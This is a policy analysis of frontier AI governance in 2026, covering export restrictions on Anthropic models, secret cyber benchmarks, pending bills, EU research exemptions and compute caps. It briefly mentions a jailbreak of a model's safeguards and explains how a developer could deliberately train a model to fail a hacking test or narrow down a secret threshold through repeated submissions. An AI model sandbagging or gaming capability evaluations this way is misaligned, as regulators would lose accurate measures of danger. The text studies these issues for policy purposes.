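On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to suspend access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including its own employees. The company had no reliable way to sort its users by nationality, so within hours it withdrew both models from everyone, as Rozenshtein (2026) recounts in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. Rozenshtein, a law professor, thinks the department most likely used its power to impose an export licence requirement by letter, which takes effect without public rulemaking. The department had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but the government had never enforced export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

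The government relaxed the ban in stages. On 26 June it let Anthropic offer Mythos 5 to a group of large American companies and agencies. On 30 June the Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on both models, and by 1 July Fable 5 was available to the public worldwide again.

OpenAI had meanwhile planned an open launch of GPT-5.6, but on 26 June it released the model only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. It said that officials had asked for the limited launch. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared the model for a broad release, according to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank often critical of the administration.

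The immediate cause of the action against Anthropic was a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead official on AI, said a trusted partner of both the company and the government had shown how to get past Fable's safeguards. Press reports identified the partner as Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Sacks said the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic refused to fix the safeguards or withdraw the model. But Anthropic said the jailbreak was narrow and exposed a handful of minor software flaws, which the government already knew about and which other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find.

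No announced threshold governed the decision. The benchmark wasn't due until 1 August, and the order had described access before release, but Fable 5 was already on the market. Even a finished benchmark might not have settled the matter. A test of a model's underlying hacking ability would give the same result before and after a jailbreak, which changes only how easily users can reach that ability. The European Commission disregards safeguards when it classifies a model, whereas the American government apparently tolerated a public release while it trusted the safeguards and intervened when it stopped trusting them.

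A published capability threshold would still have made the decision easier to judge. If Anthropic was right about GPT-5.5, a rule based on that ability would have covered both companies' models. Rozenshtein writes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking skills. Without a stated threshold or the test results, outsiders can't tell whether Fable 5 was more dangerous or whether the government was harder on Anthropic. The company was already fighting the Pentagon in court over its designation as a supply chain risk, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export restriction. These facts give some reason for suspicion, but they don't show that the security concern was a pretext.

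### Licensing without rules, or room to respond

The administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August but declined to publish it. The Center for American Progress argues that the framework, the export letter and the limited launch of GPT-5.6 together amount to a licensing system. Congress passed no law creating one, but the government decides which standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can use it. On this view, the June letter made later requests hard to refuse because every developer had seen what could happen to a company that resisted.

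The order did not create a formal licence, which would make release without permission illegal. But OpenAI's conduct fits the critics' account fairly well. Two weeks after the letter to Anthropic, OpenAI changed its launch at the government's request, and Axios described the later broad release as approved by the administration. Two cases are not much evidence of a system, and OpenAI may have had its own reasons to cooperate. Still, a company with a model near the frontier would take a considerable risk by treating such a request as optional.

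The government's approach did let it act quickly. According to Sacks, the letter was a reluctant last resort after Anthropic refused to act. The restrictions lasted 18 days, and the government eased them in steps as talks continued. A statutory procedure with notices and hearings might have taken longer both to impose a ban and to lift it. A fixed compute threshold would not have helped officials, who learned about a new danger from a jailbreak rather than from the size of a training run.

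Chatham House regards the same policy changes as volatility. Days after Anthropic offered the European Union access to Mythos, the export letter took that access away. The letter also shut out foreign security teams and AI safety institutes, which could have used the models to repair systems or add to the evidence about the models. Chatham House also objects that controls imposed just before release don't slow development.

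The critics mostly accept that a government may sometimes need to stop a model. The Center for American Progress says the action over Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done something similar. Days before the letter, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for the government to have the power to block models that outside assessors find too dangerous, with protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. The disagreement is largely about procedure. Rozenshtein calls the letter "standardless" and wants Congress to set meaningful standards and a defined process.

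The government intervened again in early December, when a White House body called the SI Force gave frontier developers until the end of the month to hire outside safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

### What secrecy protects and what it costs

A classified benchmark makes it much harder for a developer to train its model to fail a hacking test. Secrecy may also be necessary because publishing realistic tasks could reveal unpatched flaws for attackers to exploit, or show which methods of attack the NSA knows about.

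The protection is incomplete because developers can learn from the answers they get. Suppose a company scores versions of its model from 0 to 100 on its own hacking test, and the NSA's benchmark ranks the versions in the same order. If the company could submit versions one at a time and find out whether each was covered, every answer would halve the range in which the threshold could lie. Five answers would narrow it to about three points. Officials could prevent this by limiting repeat requests. Secrecy also doesn't solve the problem of elicitation.

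The main drawback is uncertainty for developers. A company can predict its training compute, but it can't predict whether a model will exceed a capability threshold it isn't allowed to see. It can ask the government, but WSGR Data Advisor notes that the order sets no deadline for a reply and doesn't define "advanced cyber capabilities". Officials share the results only "as appropriate". A company that asks months before a launch might still have no answer on launch day. It would also have little basis for contesting a designation, whereas a developer above the European compute threshold can see the number and submit evidence against the presumption.

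A cautious developer might prefer not to ask whether its model is covered, because an NSA finding that it is could help justify an export restriction. After June, though, a developer might also fear receiving a letter if it did not ask. Under the order, companies must weigh these risks without knowing how the government will use what it learns.

Outsiders are in a worse position than developers. An auditor can in principle check a compute threshold by comparing chip records with the reported total, but competitors and the public can't check that officials ran the same classified benchmark on every model or applied the same cutoff. The Center for American Progress describes hypothetical abuses in which officials give one political party's national committee early access to a model before an election while denying it to the other, or hold back one company's product while approving a rival's.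 Nobody outside the process could rule out such abuses.

The government could drop much of this secrecy without weakening the test. It could publish a description of the ability that matters, such as breaking into a well-defended company network without human help, and classify only the tasks and results. AI companies' safety frameworks already describe their thresholds in words. Auditors with security clearance could check that evaluators treat companies alike. The Center for American Progress would add mandatory disclosure of any restriction, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override.

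Whether or not it is secret, a cyber benchmark has one advantage over a compute threshold: it can cover strong models that took comparatively little computation to train, such as the Claude models that took less than 10²⁶ FLOP. But the order provides no easy way to choose which models to test before release and relies on developers to come forward. That may work while a few American companies have the strongest models, but it would work less well if many others, some of them abroad, reached the same level.

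The test is also narrow, because the 2026 order bases the designation on cyber ability. A model that could help someone make a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would not be covered, although Executive Order 14110 had included biological weapons in its definition. The Center for American Progress describes covered models more broadly, as general-purpose systems that match or exceed the most advanced ones, which is close to the European definition of high-impact capabilities. Since the framework is secret, readers can't check whether officials have designated models only for their cyber ability.

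### Three bills to put the power into law

Members of Congress have proposed three main bills to give the federal government explicit authority over frontier models, but none has become law. Hashim and colleagues report that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
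|---|---|---|---|
| Who assesses the models | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Power over release | Government can block dangerous models | Developer needs approval before release | Commerce Secretary can block release |
| Status on 4 December 2026 | July version in committee, with a later revision by one sponsor | Introduced in the Senate on 3 December | Discussion draft |

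The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) starts with a compute threshold, defining a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations. This count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning by the developer. A foundation model must be trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. The definition is close to California's and would exclude the Claude models below 10²⁶, however well they did on the NSA's benchmark.

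The bill considers capability at a later stage. Large developers would have to set their own risk thresholds and assess whether each frontier model had an ability that could pose a catastrophic risk. The bill defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with a weapon, committing certain crimes without meaningful oversight, or escaping control. Licensed outside bodies would judge whether the largest developers' safeguards were adequate. A body seeking a licence would have to explain how its benchmarks would keep pace with new models, and it would lose the licence if its methods became obsolete. This is a sensible way to deal with benchmark saturation, provided the regulator notices in time that a body's methods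 are out of date.

LawAI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* describes a common arrangement in which Congress writes a basic definition and an agency issues a more technical one that it can update. The July FRONTIER Act follows this arrangement only in part, because the regulator may raise the compute threshold but not lower it. The regulator must review the threshold at least every two years and take better algorithms into account, with the aim of covering the models that present catastrophic risk and excluding the rest. But better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold. If the compute needed for a given ability halves every eight months, the usual estimate, an ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP now would take 1.25 × 10²⁵ after two years. A regulator who concluded that models at that level were dangerous could refuse to raise the threshold further but could not lower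 it to cover them.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced this version with several colleagues on 23 July. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page lists it as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. The bill would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a model in an emergency, even inside the company that built it, according to the forum post *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*. It would also stop states from passing new laws on frontier transparency, auditing and incident reporting. Trahan has since proposed a revision that would allow stronger state laws, but Obernolte has not formally joined it.

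Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a full licensing regime for advanced models. Hashim and colleagues see it as formalising what the administration already does. According to Schiff's announcement, carried by Targeted News Service, the bill targets "the most advanced--and most dangerous--AI development". "Most advanced" and "most dangerous" are different standards, and a licensing law has to choose which one determines who needs a licence.

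The SAFE AI Act has the broadest powers of the three and is the only one with current sponsors from both parties. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes the Act's subject as frontier artificial intelligence. That phrase could refer to a compute threshold, a capability threshold or both, and the choice would determine whether the Act covered a very capable model trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP. Capability would clearly matter for covered models. Government evaluators would test them before a company used them internally as well as before release, and the models would have to meet federal safety standards. Testing before internal use partly answers Chatham House's objection that controls at release come too late to affect development.

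The draft would also let the Commerce Department's AI testing centre require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow, or limit the inputs to development. A company could then break the rules because its model had improved too quickly, even if the model was within every fixed capability limit. To enforce a growth limit, the centre would need repeated measurements on a stable scale, which is harder than checking once whether a model has passed a threshold.

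Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect after 18 months, though the power to halt a model in an emergency would come almost immediately. If the compute needed for a given ability halves every eight months, it would fall nearly fivefold in that time. The sponsors are still asking for comments on the text. Any bill that Congress hasn't passed by the end of its term in early January will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it in a Congress under Democratic control.

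## Where research and publication come back into scope

Under the laws that use compute thresholds, a researcher can publish a new training method without telling anyone. A researcher who publishes the trained model has less freedom, because the weights are a working system as well as a scientific result. Research also comes back into scope when a government wants to prevent a capability from appearing, since better methods would otherwise make the compute limit ineffective. AI companies have begun to withhold much of their research, though no law requires it.

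### Research exemptions in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act makes two exceptions for research. Article 2 excludes models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. The definition of a general-purpose model also leaves out models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before they reach the market. A university can therefore train a large model, run experiments on it and publish papers about the results without taking on duties under the Act.

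The second exception protects a company less if it plans to sell its model. A developer that expects to pass 10²⁵ FLOP may have to notify the Commission before the main pre-training run, long before the model reaches the market. The two rules seem consistent only if the developer's plans matter, so that a company can't describe the main training run of a future product as research.

Suppose a university linguistics group trains a language model with 2 × 10²³ FLOP, which would cost about $260,000 by the earlier H100 calculation. The model is outside the Act while it stays on the university's computers. The group then uploads the weights to a public repository so that others can check its results. The European Commission gives a first upload of this kind as an example of placing a model on the market, and a free download still counts. The group is the provider, not the company that runs the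 repository. If several institutions built the model together, the coordinator is usually the provider. A university outside Europe could have the same duties if it makes the model available in Europe.

The group could still argue that it has not placed the model on the market. Under the Act, a developer does so only by supplying the model in the course of a commercial activity, and a university that gives away a research result may not be doing that. The Commission says such cases need individual assessment. The group could also rely on Article 2, but it would struggle to show that research is the model's sole purpose once anyone can download it and build a product on it. A university with a spin-off company or an industrial sponsor would have a weaker case.

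If the defence failed, the duties would be fairly light. The Act's open-source exemption removes the duties to keep a technical file and to supply documentation to firms that build on the model. Under the same exemption, developers outside the Union do not have to appoint a representative there. The university would still need a copyright policy and a public summary of its training data, because published weights reveal little about where the data came from.

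Some cautious researchers would not qualify for this exemption, because the licence must let anyone obtain, use, change and redistribute the model without paying. Research-only licences and bans on redistribution fail that condition. Charging companies while letting academics use the model for free counts as monetisation, which also rules out the exemption. Researchers may verify users' identities if they don't discriminate unfairly, and may forbid particular uses that would seriously endanger public safety. A research-only licence might help the linguistics group argue that its upload wasn't commercial, but if that argument failed, the licence would disqualify the group from the exemption.

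### Open weights above the systemic-risk line

The open-source exemption ends once a model carries systemic risk. A developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and posts the weights must document, test and secure it just as a company selling access would. The European Commission explains that an open release already provides much of the transparency that the documentation duties are meant to ensure. That justifies relaxing those duties for ordinary models, but it has no bearing on whether a model could cause large-scale harm.

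Some of the duties are poorly suited to published weights. A developer has to protect its weights from theft, which is pointless once the weights are published. The Act's recitals allow for this by calling for security throughout the model's life only "if appropriate". The Commission can order a recall, but that would not remove the copies people had already downloaded. The developer therefore has to find any serious danger before it uploads the weights. This is the closest the Act comes to a review before publication, although the developer does the review itself and needs no permission to publish.

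Few scientists will face these duties directly, because a 10²⁵ FLOP training run costs about $13 million. But academics who study the internals of advanced models depend mostly on companies that publish weights. If a company responded to the duties by offering its next model only as an online service, those academics could not study its internals, even though no rule restricted their own work.

### Weights as exports and as speech

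American law has addressed published weights mainly through export controls. Giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can count as an export to that person's home country, known as a deemed export. A laboratory with controlled weights might therefore need a licence before a foreign doctoral student could work on them. But the export regulations exempt widely disseminated software, so a researcher might need a licence to send weights to one colleague abroad, though not to post them publicly. The Harvard Law Review blog essay *Is Access to Fable an Export?* connects this exemption to the First Amendment's protection of free access to information.

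The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025, kept this distinction. It would have created an export category for the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, but excluded published weights. The Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025.

Exempting published weights from export controls looks backwards as a security measure, since publication gives the weights to the people the controls are meant to exclude. The practical argument for the exemption is that requiring a licence achieves nothing once the weights are public. That argument doesn't cover the first upload, when a control could have the most effect.

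The Commerce Department's June 2026 letter to Anthropic also raised the question of whether someone who uses a model through an online service receives the model itself. A Harvard Law Review essay doubts that they do, since the user sends a prompt and gets an answer without ever seeing the weights or the code. The department has treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules, and in 2016 it wrote that a technology is not released merely because someone could access it. The department could reply that users can extract a model's abilities through distillation. But engineers can also reconstruct a program's source code from its machine-readable version, with difficulty, and the regulations don't treat sharing that version with a foreign national as a deemed export. If the essay is right, a developer transfers a model by publishing its weights but not by hosting it.

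The First Amendment could limit any American rule against publishing weights if courts regard them as speech. Supporters of that view can cite *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a dispute over export rules for encryption software, in which a federal appeals court held that the Constitution protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Weights are a harder case because nobody learns much by reading billions of numbers, whereas a programmer can learn from source code how its author solved a problem. But researchers do study weights with software, and they publish them partly so that others can check their results.

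Courts could also accept that weights are speech and still allow governments to regulate them. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court agreed that code is speech but upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did. This approach seems to suit weights better, since most people who download them want to run them. It would probably also favour a compute threshold, which counts operations, over a restriction on papers, because American courts are more suspicious of rules that depend on what a publication says.

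In a lawsuit filed on 23 June 2026, a legal technology company challenged the June letter on related grounds, arguing that Fable 5 counted as "informational materials", which American sanctions law puts beyond the president's control. Harvard Law Review considers that description arguable but notes that the Commerce Department relied on a different statute, which has no such limit. The government lifted the restrictions a week after the company sued, so a court may never have to decide the question.

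### A compute cap that comes with limits on research

A law that requires testing above a compute threshold remains useful even when better methods let models below the threshold catch up. A cap meant to prevent a capability entirely is much more vulnerable, because a single model below the cap could defeat it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) therefore combines a compute cap with restrictions on research. The four authors, all of whom work at MIRI, define superintelligence as AI capable enough to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. They want a coalition led by the United States and China to prevent anyone from building it until researchers know how to do so safely.

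Their draft contains three compute thresholds:

| Compute used | What the draft requires above that amount |
|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | The developer submits its code and data, and inspectors from the United States and China must approve the run in writing |
| 10²³ FLOP of further training on an existing model | Ban |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban, apart from exceptions for activities such as medical technology and self-driving cars |

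The ban on new models starts at 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. It would have prevented OpenAI from training gpt-oss-120b, which Epoch AI puts at 4.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. There is a separate limit on further training because of open-weight models. Scher and colleagues accept that governments can't stop people from using weights that are already public, but think they can stop anyone from changing those models very much. Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100 chips would have to keep their chips in a monitored facility.

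Like other defenders of compute thresholds, Scher and colleagues would rather limit capability, but they need a measure that governments can apply before training.

Article VIII would restrict research into improvements in training general-purpose models that would "significantly increase" capabilities toward superintelligence or "dramatically reduce" the compute required. It would also restrict research into ways to train models outside monitored facilities, better AI chips, and better methods of manufacturing them. An international body would classify each restricted activity as controlled or prohibited. Researchers could continue controlled work under monitoring. Governments would have to prevent prohibited work and could not fund, teach or publish it. Research on specific applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, would remain unrestricted as long as it didn't advance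 general abilities.

Article VIII exists because capability comes from both compute and methods, so limiting only compute would let progress continue through methods. Scher and colleagues assume that the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, close to the usual estimate. At that rate, an ability that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would take 10²² in a little over four years. By their calculation, 16 H100s could perform that many operations in about a week, so a developer could do it without a monitored facility or approval. Eventually an ordinary home computer would be enough. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor home computers and think it would be wrong to try.

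Another concern is that algorithms could improve suddenly. By one estimate, the Transformer alone cut the compute needed to reach a given level of performance 7.2-fold, equal to nearly two years of progress at the usual rate. Inspectors might have little warning of another invention like it. A different approach to AI might also need far less compute than current methods.

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) support part of this argument in *How to Catch a GPU*. They compare eight proposals for international agreements to see which controls would fail first as the compute needed for a violation falls. They conclude that monitoring known facilities and tracking new chips should remain workable for some time, but finding hidden chips would not. Satellites can reliably detect a data centre with about 10,000 H100s or equivalent, but might miss smaller ones. If the compute needed falls threefold a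 year, a project that needs 10,000 chips now would need 16 in just under six years. The analysis borrows much of its structure from Scher and colleagues, so it isn't fully independent. It also leaves out consumer graphics cards, which would make detection even harder.

### The scoping problem inside Article VIII

One objection is that Article VIII brings back the scoping problem. The agreement would cover the earlier example, a paper that halves the compute needed for training, only if a halving counts as a dramatic reduction. A reviewer might reasonably decide that it doesn't, since ordinary progress achieves a halving about every eight months. But ten such papers, if their savings multiplied, would cut the compute needed about a thousandfold. To keep the cap effective, the body would have to restrict modest improvements too, and that restriction would cover much of the field's ordinary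 work.

The exemption for specific applications has a similar weakness. "Attention Is All You Need" (2017) introduced the Transformer and tested it mainly on translation. A reviewer at the time could easily have classed the paper as applied research, but the Transformer later became the basis of nearly all general-purpose language models.

Scher and colleagues accept some of this. They call research restrictions "controversial and normally a bad idea", and hope to keep the damage outside AI negligible even if the rule has to be fairly broad within AI. In their draft, the international body would supplement the definition by answering researchers' questions about the boundary, and could revise it. Its head could tighten the rules immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the coalition's leading governments approved it. Any training run above 10²² FLOP could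 use only techniques on an approved list, so an inspector would only have to check whether a method is on the list, not judge how dangerous it might be.

The draft implies a further reply but doesn't quite state it. The official who wanted to prevent a bank break-in had to guess what readers would do with a paper. Under Article VIII, the reviewer has to decide whether a method makes general-purpose models cheaper or more capable, which experiments can partly answer. The reviewer can ignore the paper's uses because the agreement treats general capability as the danger.

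This makes the scoping problem easier, but it has serious drawbacks. A better translation system and a better hacking model may both depend on the same training method, and the agreement would hold back both. Reviewers would also still have to predict some effects. Gundlach and colleagues found that most of the value of some improvements appears only at large scale, and the agreement would prohibit the large trial that could measure it. Whether these drawbacks are acceptable depends mainly on how likely one thinks it is that superintelligence would kill everyone. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10 percent chance would justify accepting them. Someone who puts the risk much lower, or who thinks governments would abuse the controls, will probably conclude that the research limits do more harm than good.

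Enforcing the restrictions would mean watching people as well as machines. The draft suggests interviewing researchers, monitoring where they work and placing American and Chinese auditors inside some organisations. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because top AI companies employ only about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. But the leading conferences attract about 70,000 people, and millions have basic technical knowledge of AI. Scher and colleagues admit that a few people with ordinary computers could work unnoticed on an unconventional approach.

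An American ban on teaching or publishing a training method would also raise the speech question more sharply than a rule on weights, because a paper is plainly speech. Scher and colleagues cite the "born secret" rule for nuclear weapons information as a precedent. In 1979, the government tried to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from describing how a hydrogen bomb works, but it dropped the case as moot before the Supreme Court could settle the doubts about that rule.

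No government has adopted the agreement, and its authors say the political will for it doesn't exist yet. The threshold laws now in force contain nothing like Article VIII. Research limits become hard to avoid only when a government uses a compute threshold as a lasting ban. Larsen and colleagues would also prefer to pair a perplexity limit with limits on pre-training research.

### What companies keep to themselves

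Companies already restrict publication without a treaty. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic gave METR a high level of access but could redact anything that wasn't public. METR could disclose any redactions and say whether the findings depended on the missing material.

METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers can see what is missing. But they can't weigh the evidence themselves, and METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations.

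Redactions mattered less in METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions marked in the text. The report assessed whether AI agents inside the companies might act against their developers' wishes. Evidence about that probably helps a competitor less than evidence about how to do research faster, so the difference in redactions doesn't necessarily mean that Anthropic became more secretive during the year.

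Anthropic's stated reason could be commercial, safety-related, or both. A rival that learned the company's methods could take its customers, and could also build dangerous models sooner, leaving everyone less time to prepare. Because the same redaction prevents both, it doesn't by itself show which concern motivated Anthropic.

A company's other conduct gives better clues about whether safety is its main concern. If it is, the company should be willing to show the material to auditors or regulators who will keep it secret, as Anthropic did with METR, and to give up some of its own use of a dangerous method. A company that keeps a method secret but continues to use it slows down only other developers. According to a report in *Science* that the blog Roughly Daily quotes, the computer scientist Emma Pierson argues that AI research risks speeding up dangerous models whether companies publish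 it or keep it secret. OpenAI's treatment of GPT-2 was easier to read as a safety measure because the company published its paper and withheld the full model.

Other reports describe a wider move towards secrecy. According to the headline of the *Science* article, the top AI start-ups "are barely publishing their research". The Information reported in June 2026 that Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of Databricks and Perplexity, was encouraging academics to publish more open research because frontier companies were sharing less. *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), describes a study that found AI companies withholding key information about their models and business.

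Companies still publish some kinds of work. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,178 safety and reliability papers from five leading companies and six American universities, out of 9,439 papers on generative AI. It found that the companies' research increasingly concentrated on aligning and testing models before release. This pattern fits either a safety motive or a commercial one. Safety research can help every developer avoid accidents, so a company concerned about safety would want to share it. Sharing it also usually gives away less of a commercial lead than sharing a cheaper training method would.

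The safety argument is weakest for basic facts about a model. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development*, a chapter of its 2026 AI Index, reports that companies no longer disclose the training code, parameter counts, data-set sizes or training times of several of the most resource-intensive models, including ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Training code could help someone build a model. A criminal could do little with a parameter count, though a competitor might infer something from it about the model's cost and design.

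Outsiders need several of these figures to check a model against a compute threshold, whether they calculate its training compute from its design or from the chips used. The European Commission can demand the figures from a developer, but academics, journalists and competitors often have to estimate compute from test scores.

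## Adding company size, reach or a second test

Some lawmakers and researchers want to improve on rules that depend on a single measurement of a single model. Some would assign legal duties based on facts about the company, such as its revenue or spending, which companies still record even though they now disclose less about how they train their models. Others would count a model's users, or use training compute only to choose which models to test.

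### Duties that follow the company

California's SB 53 adds a revenue test to its compute threshold. A developer above the compute threshold becomes a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year, according to AGORA's database entry for the law, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Only large developers must publish a safety framework and summarise their risk assessments. A smaller company above the compute threshold can limit its public report on a new model to basic facts such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses, which don't show whether the model would help someone make a weapon.

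The $500 million revenue test started at $100 million, a figure the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection chose to avoid overburdening small start-ups. Legislators later raised it to $500 million and excluded models below the compute threshold in response to opponents' concerns, as the committee records in *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025).

A company's revenue is not closely related to how dangerous its models are. By the earlier calculation for H100 chips, a 10²⁶ FLOP training run costs about $130 million, so a company with $400 million in revenue could pay for three in a year and still have only the lighter duties. A laboratory funded by investors might have no revenue at all. The legislature acknowledged in the law's findings that models from smaller companies may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that it may then need to pass another law.

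*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) makes a much broader case for regulating companies. Its sample wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on developing broadly capable AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Spending is a better measure than revenue because it includes well-funded laboratories that have no customers.

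They argue partly that compute thresholds miss strong models such as OpenAI's o1-mini, and partly that many risks don't come from any one model. A foreign government might steal an unpublished training method, or an employee might sabotage a company's safety systems. A company might also own a skilled autonomous agent that lacks dangerous biological data and a weaker model that has it, and the two together could be more dangerous than either alone. A law on individual models would be hard to apply to these cases, while a law on companies could cover security, staff and internal decisions. A law on companies also wouldn't need to define when an altered model becomes a new one, because a developer could regularly report any major new abilities it had found in any of its models.

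Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI with banking, where American law often regulates the firm, and contrast it with medicine, where regulators approve each drug. Once a drug has left the factory, its maker's actions seldom make it riskier, but a failure inside a bank can quickly make a safe product risky. The comparison with banking works well for a model that a company runs on its own machines and keeps updating. An open-weight model is more like a drug, since its developer can't change the copies people have downloaded.

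A company trigger can be applied before training starts, because a developer already knows last year's revenue and this year's budget. Outsiders can also check it fairly well, since auditors already examine company accounts, but someone would have to decide how much of a large technology firm's research budget counts as AI. A company might try to split itself into parts that each spend less than $1 billion, but courts and regulators have long treated firms under common control as one.

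The main weakness of company thresholds is that a small firm can have a dangerous model. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Newsom requested after vetoing SB 1047, advises against generic company measures such as headcount. It cites DeepSeek as evidence that small organisations can build hugely influential and potentially risky models. It also warns that a threshold based on overall size could cover an enormous company in another industry that is only experimenting with AI. Measuring AI spending would avoid covering that company but could still miss a small firm with a dangerous model. At the earlier rate for H100 chips, the final training run for a model like gpt-oss-120b would cost about $6 million, less than 1 percent of Ball and Ramakrishnan's threshold. Their sample definition also leaves out a firm that builds only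 models of protein sequences, however much it spends.

Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that a company trigger may be inadequate if dangerous abilities spread to models well behind the frontier. They think the largest developers would still need their own rules, but admit they have no very good answer for everyone else. This is a serious concession because the compute needed for a given ability is falling, which makes such a spread likely.

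Any fixed threshold gives companies a reason to stay just below it. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026), which adapts international banking rules, proposes a trigger that depends on how fast capabilities have recently risen across a group of designated laboratories. Companies would find it harder to time releases around a moving trigger, but honest developers would also find it harder to predict their duties.

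### Counting users

The EU's AI Act treats a model's reach as a source of systemic risk alongside its capabilities, and presumes a high impact on the market once a model is available to 10,000 registered business users in the Union. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Joint Research Centre, proposes measuring reach as the number of people who interact with a model directly. Someone who only reads an article that a model wrote doesn't count, because otherwise almost every internet user would be within reach of every major model.

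The study is about harms that become serious only when a model has many users. A chatbot that tended to argue against regulating AI might change a few minds among a thousand users, but it could shift public debate if tens of millions of people consulted it. Stereotypes and false claims about climate change could spread in the same way, even from a model far behind the frontier. Röttger and colleagues think that harms of this kind are almost certainly happening already, but that reach alone could not plausibly cause a catastrophe.

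One proposal would require every company that offers models to more than a certain number of people, probably in the thousands, to report each model's number of users every month. A user would be someone who had sent more than a minimum number of requests. The regulator would add up the reports for each model and consider its reach if the total passed a second threshold, probably in the millions.

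Business customers make a model's users harder to count. Suppose a model has 2 million users on its developer's own website and 500 business customers, one of which has built the model into an app with 3 million users. The developer would count each business as one user, for a total of 2,000,500. Röttger and colleagues would also require the app's operator to report its users, which brings the total to about 5 million. They expect the effect of counting some people twice to be small.

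A user count is a reasonable trigger for rules on gradual harms from wide use, but a poor one for rules on weapons or hacking. A model with 200 users could be very dangerous if one of them was planning an attack. A user count could also subject a popular but unremarkable chatbot to duties that make little sense for it, such as guarding its weights against theft. In the draft code of practice that Röttger and colleagues examined, the four main risks all came from advanced capabilities, and reach was secondary.

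Because the count comes only after release, a regulator might have to wait three months for it. That is soon enough to prevent most of the harm from a slow effect on public opinion, but it may be too late to stop an attack.

Outsiders also can't reconstruct the figure. Downloads and internet searches are poor evidence of use, and surveys fail because most people don't know which version of a model they are using. The regulator would therefore depend on company reports, much as it does for compute. The count would also leave out people who run open-weight models on their own computers. Röttger and colleagues expect this group to be too small to affect the total. Leaving it out may not matter when the concern is bias, but someone who wanted help with a weapon would have good reason to run a model this way.

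### Compute first, then a test

Heim and Koessler's use of compute as a first filter amounts to a two-stage design, in which models above a compute threshold are tested and the heavier duties depend on the results. Under European law, by contrast, the heavier duties begin at the compute threshold.

As an invented example, suppose developers release 100 models in a year, and five of them could give an attacker serious help. Twenty models are above the compute line, including four of the dangerous ones. The test flags three of those four and wrongly flags two of the 16 harmless models above the line.

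| | Models | Dangerous | Harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released in the year | 100 | 5 | 95 |
| Below the compute line, not tested | 80 | 1 | 79 |
| Above the compute line, tested | 20 | 4 | 16 |
| Passed the test, no heavier duties | 15 | 1 | 14 |
| Flagged by the test, heavier duties | 5 | 3 | 2 |

With a compute threshold alone, 16 harmless models would be subject to the heavier duties. Adding the test reduces that number to two, but it also increases the number of dangerous models missed from one to two. A second stage of this kind can only remove models from the list, so it can't catch dangerous models that the first stage missed.

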